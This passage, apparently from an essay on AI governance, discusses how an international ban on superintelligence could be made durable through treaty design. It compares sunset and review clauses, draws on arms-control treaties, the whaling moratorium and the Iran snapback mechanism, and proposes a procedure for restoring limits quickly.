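| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference to decide | Three months | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002, and the treaty ended |
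| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in 2026 |

A freeze's survival depends more on what happens when governments can't agree than on how often they meet. Under a sunset clause, the ban ends unless they renew it. New START expired this way when relations between its members were very poor. A ban with five-year terms would need nine renewals to last fifty years. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, the ban would have only a 39 per cent chance of lasting that long. Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two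 years or end it. These terms seem too short for a problem that might take generations to solve.

Under a review clause, the ban continues unless governments change it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a review conference at least once a year, and the draft on the book's website proposes one every three years. Under the website draft, a majority of the council could raise the compute limits, but any single country could veto an amendment to the ban on superintelligence. If each of 190 countries independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objected would be about 15 per cent, so the ban could continue long after nearly everyone thought it safe to end.

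Whaling shows how a temporary halt with a review clause can become indefinite. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later devised a cautious method for setting quotas, which the commission accepted in 1994, but supporters of whaling never got the three-quarters majority they needed to set new quotas. Many members had come to oppose whaling on principle, so scientific evidence that some species could survive it was no longer enough to lift the ban. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

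It might be better to keep the ban in force by default, review it every few years, and allow a large majority that includes the main AI powers to relax it. An independent panel could publish its estimate of the risk before each review, as scientific panels do for the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses to stop the enforcers from entrenching themselves. Governments could apply these to the enforcers' surveillance powers but not to the ban. They might later remove the expiry dates, though, as the US Congress did in 2006 when it made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent.

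Governments would also be more willing to relax a ban if they could quickly restore it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any single member bring back United Nations sanctions without a veto from any other country. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. A similar rule could let any major power restore the previous limit on AI after a warning sign. This would stop further training, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights someone had already copied. Governments would therefore have to keep the weights of each newly approved model secure until they were confident they wouldn't need to reverse its approval.
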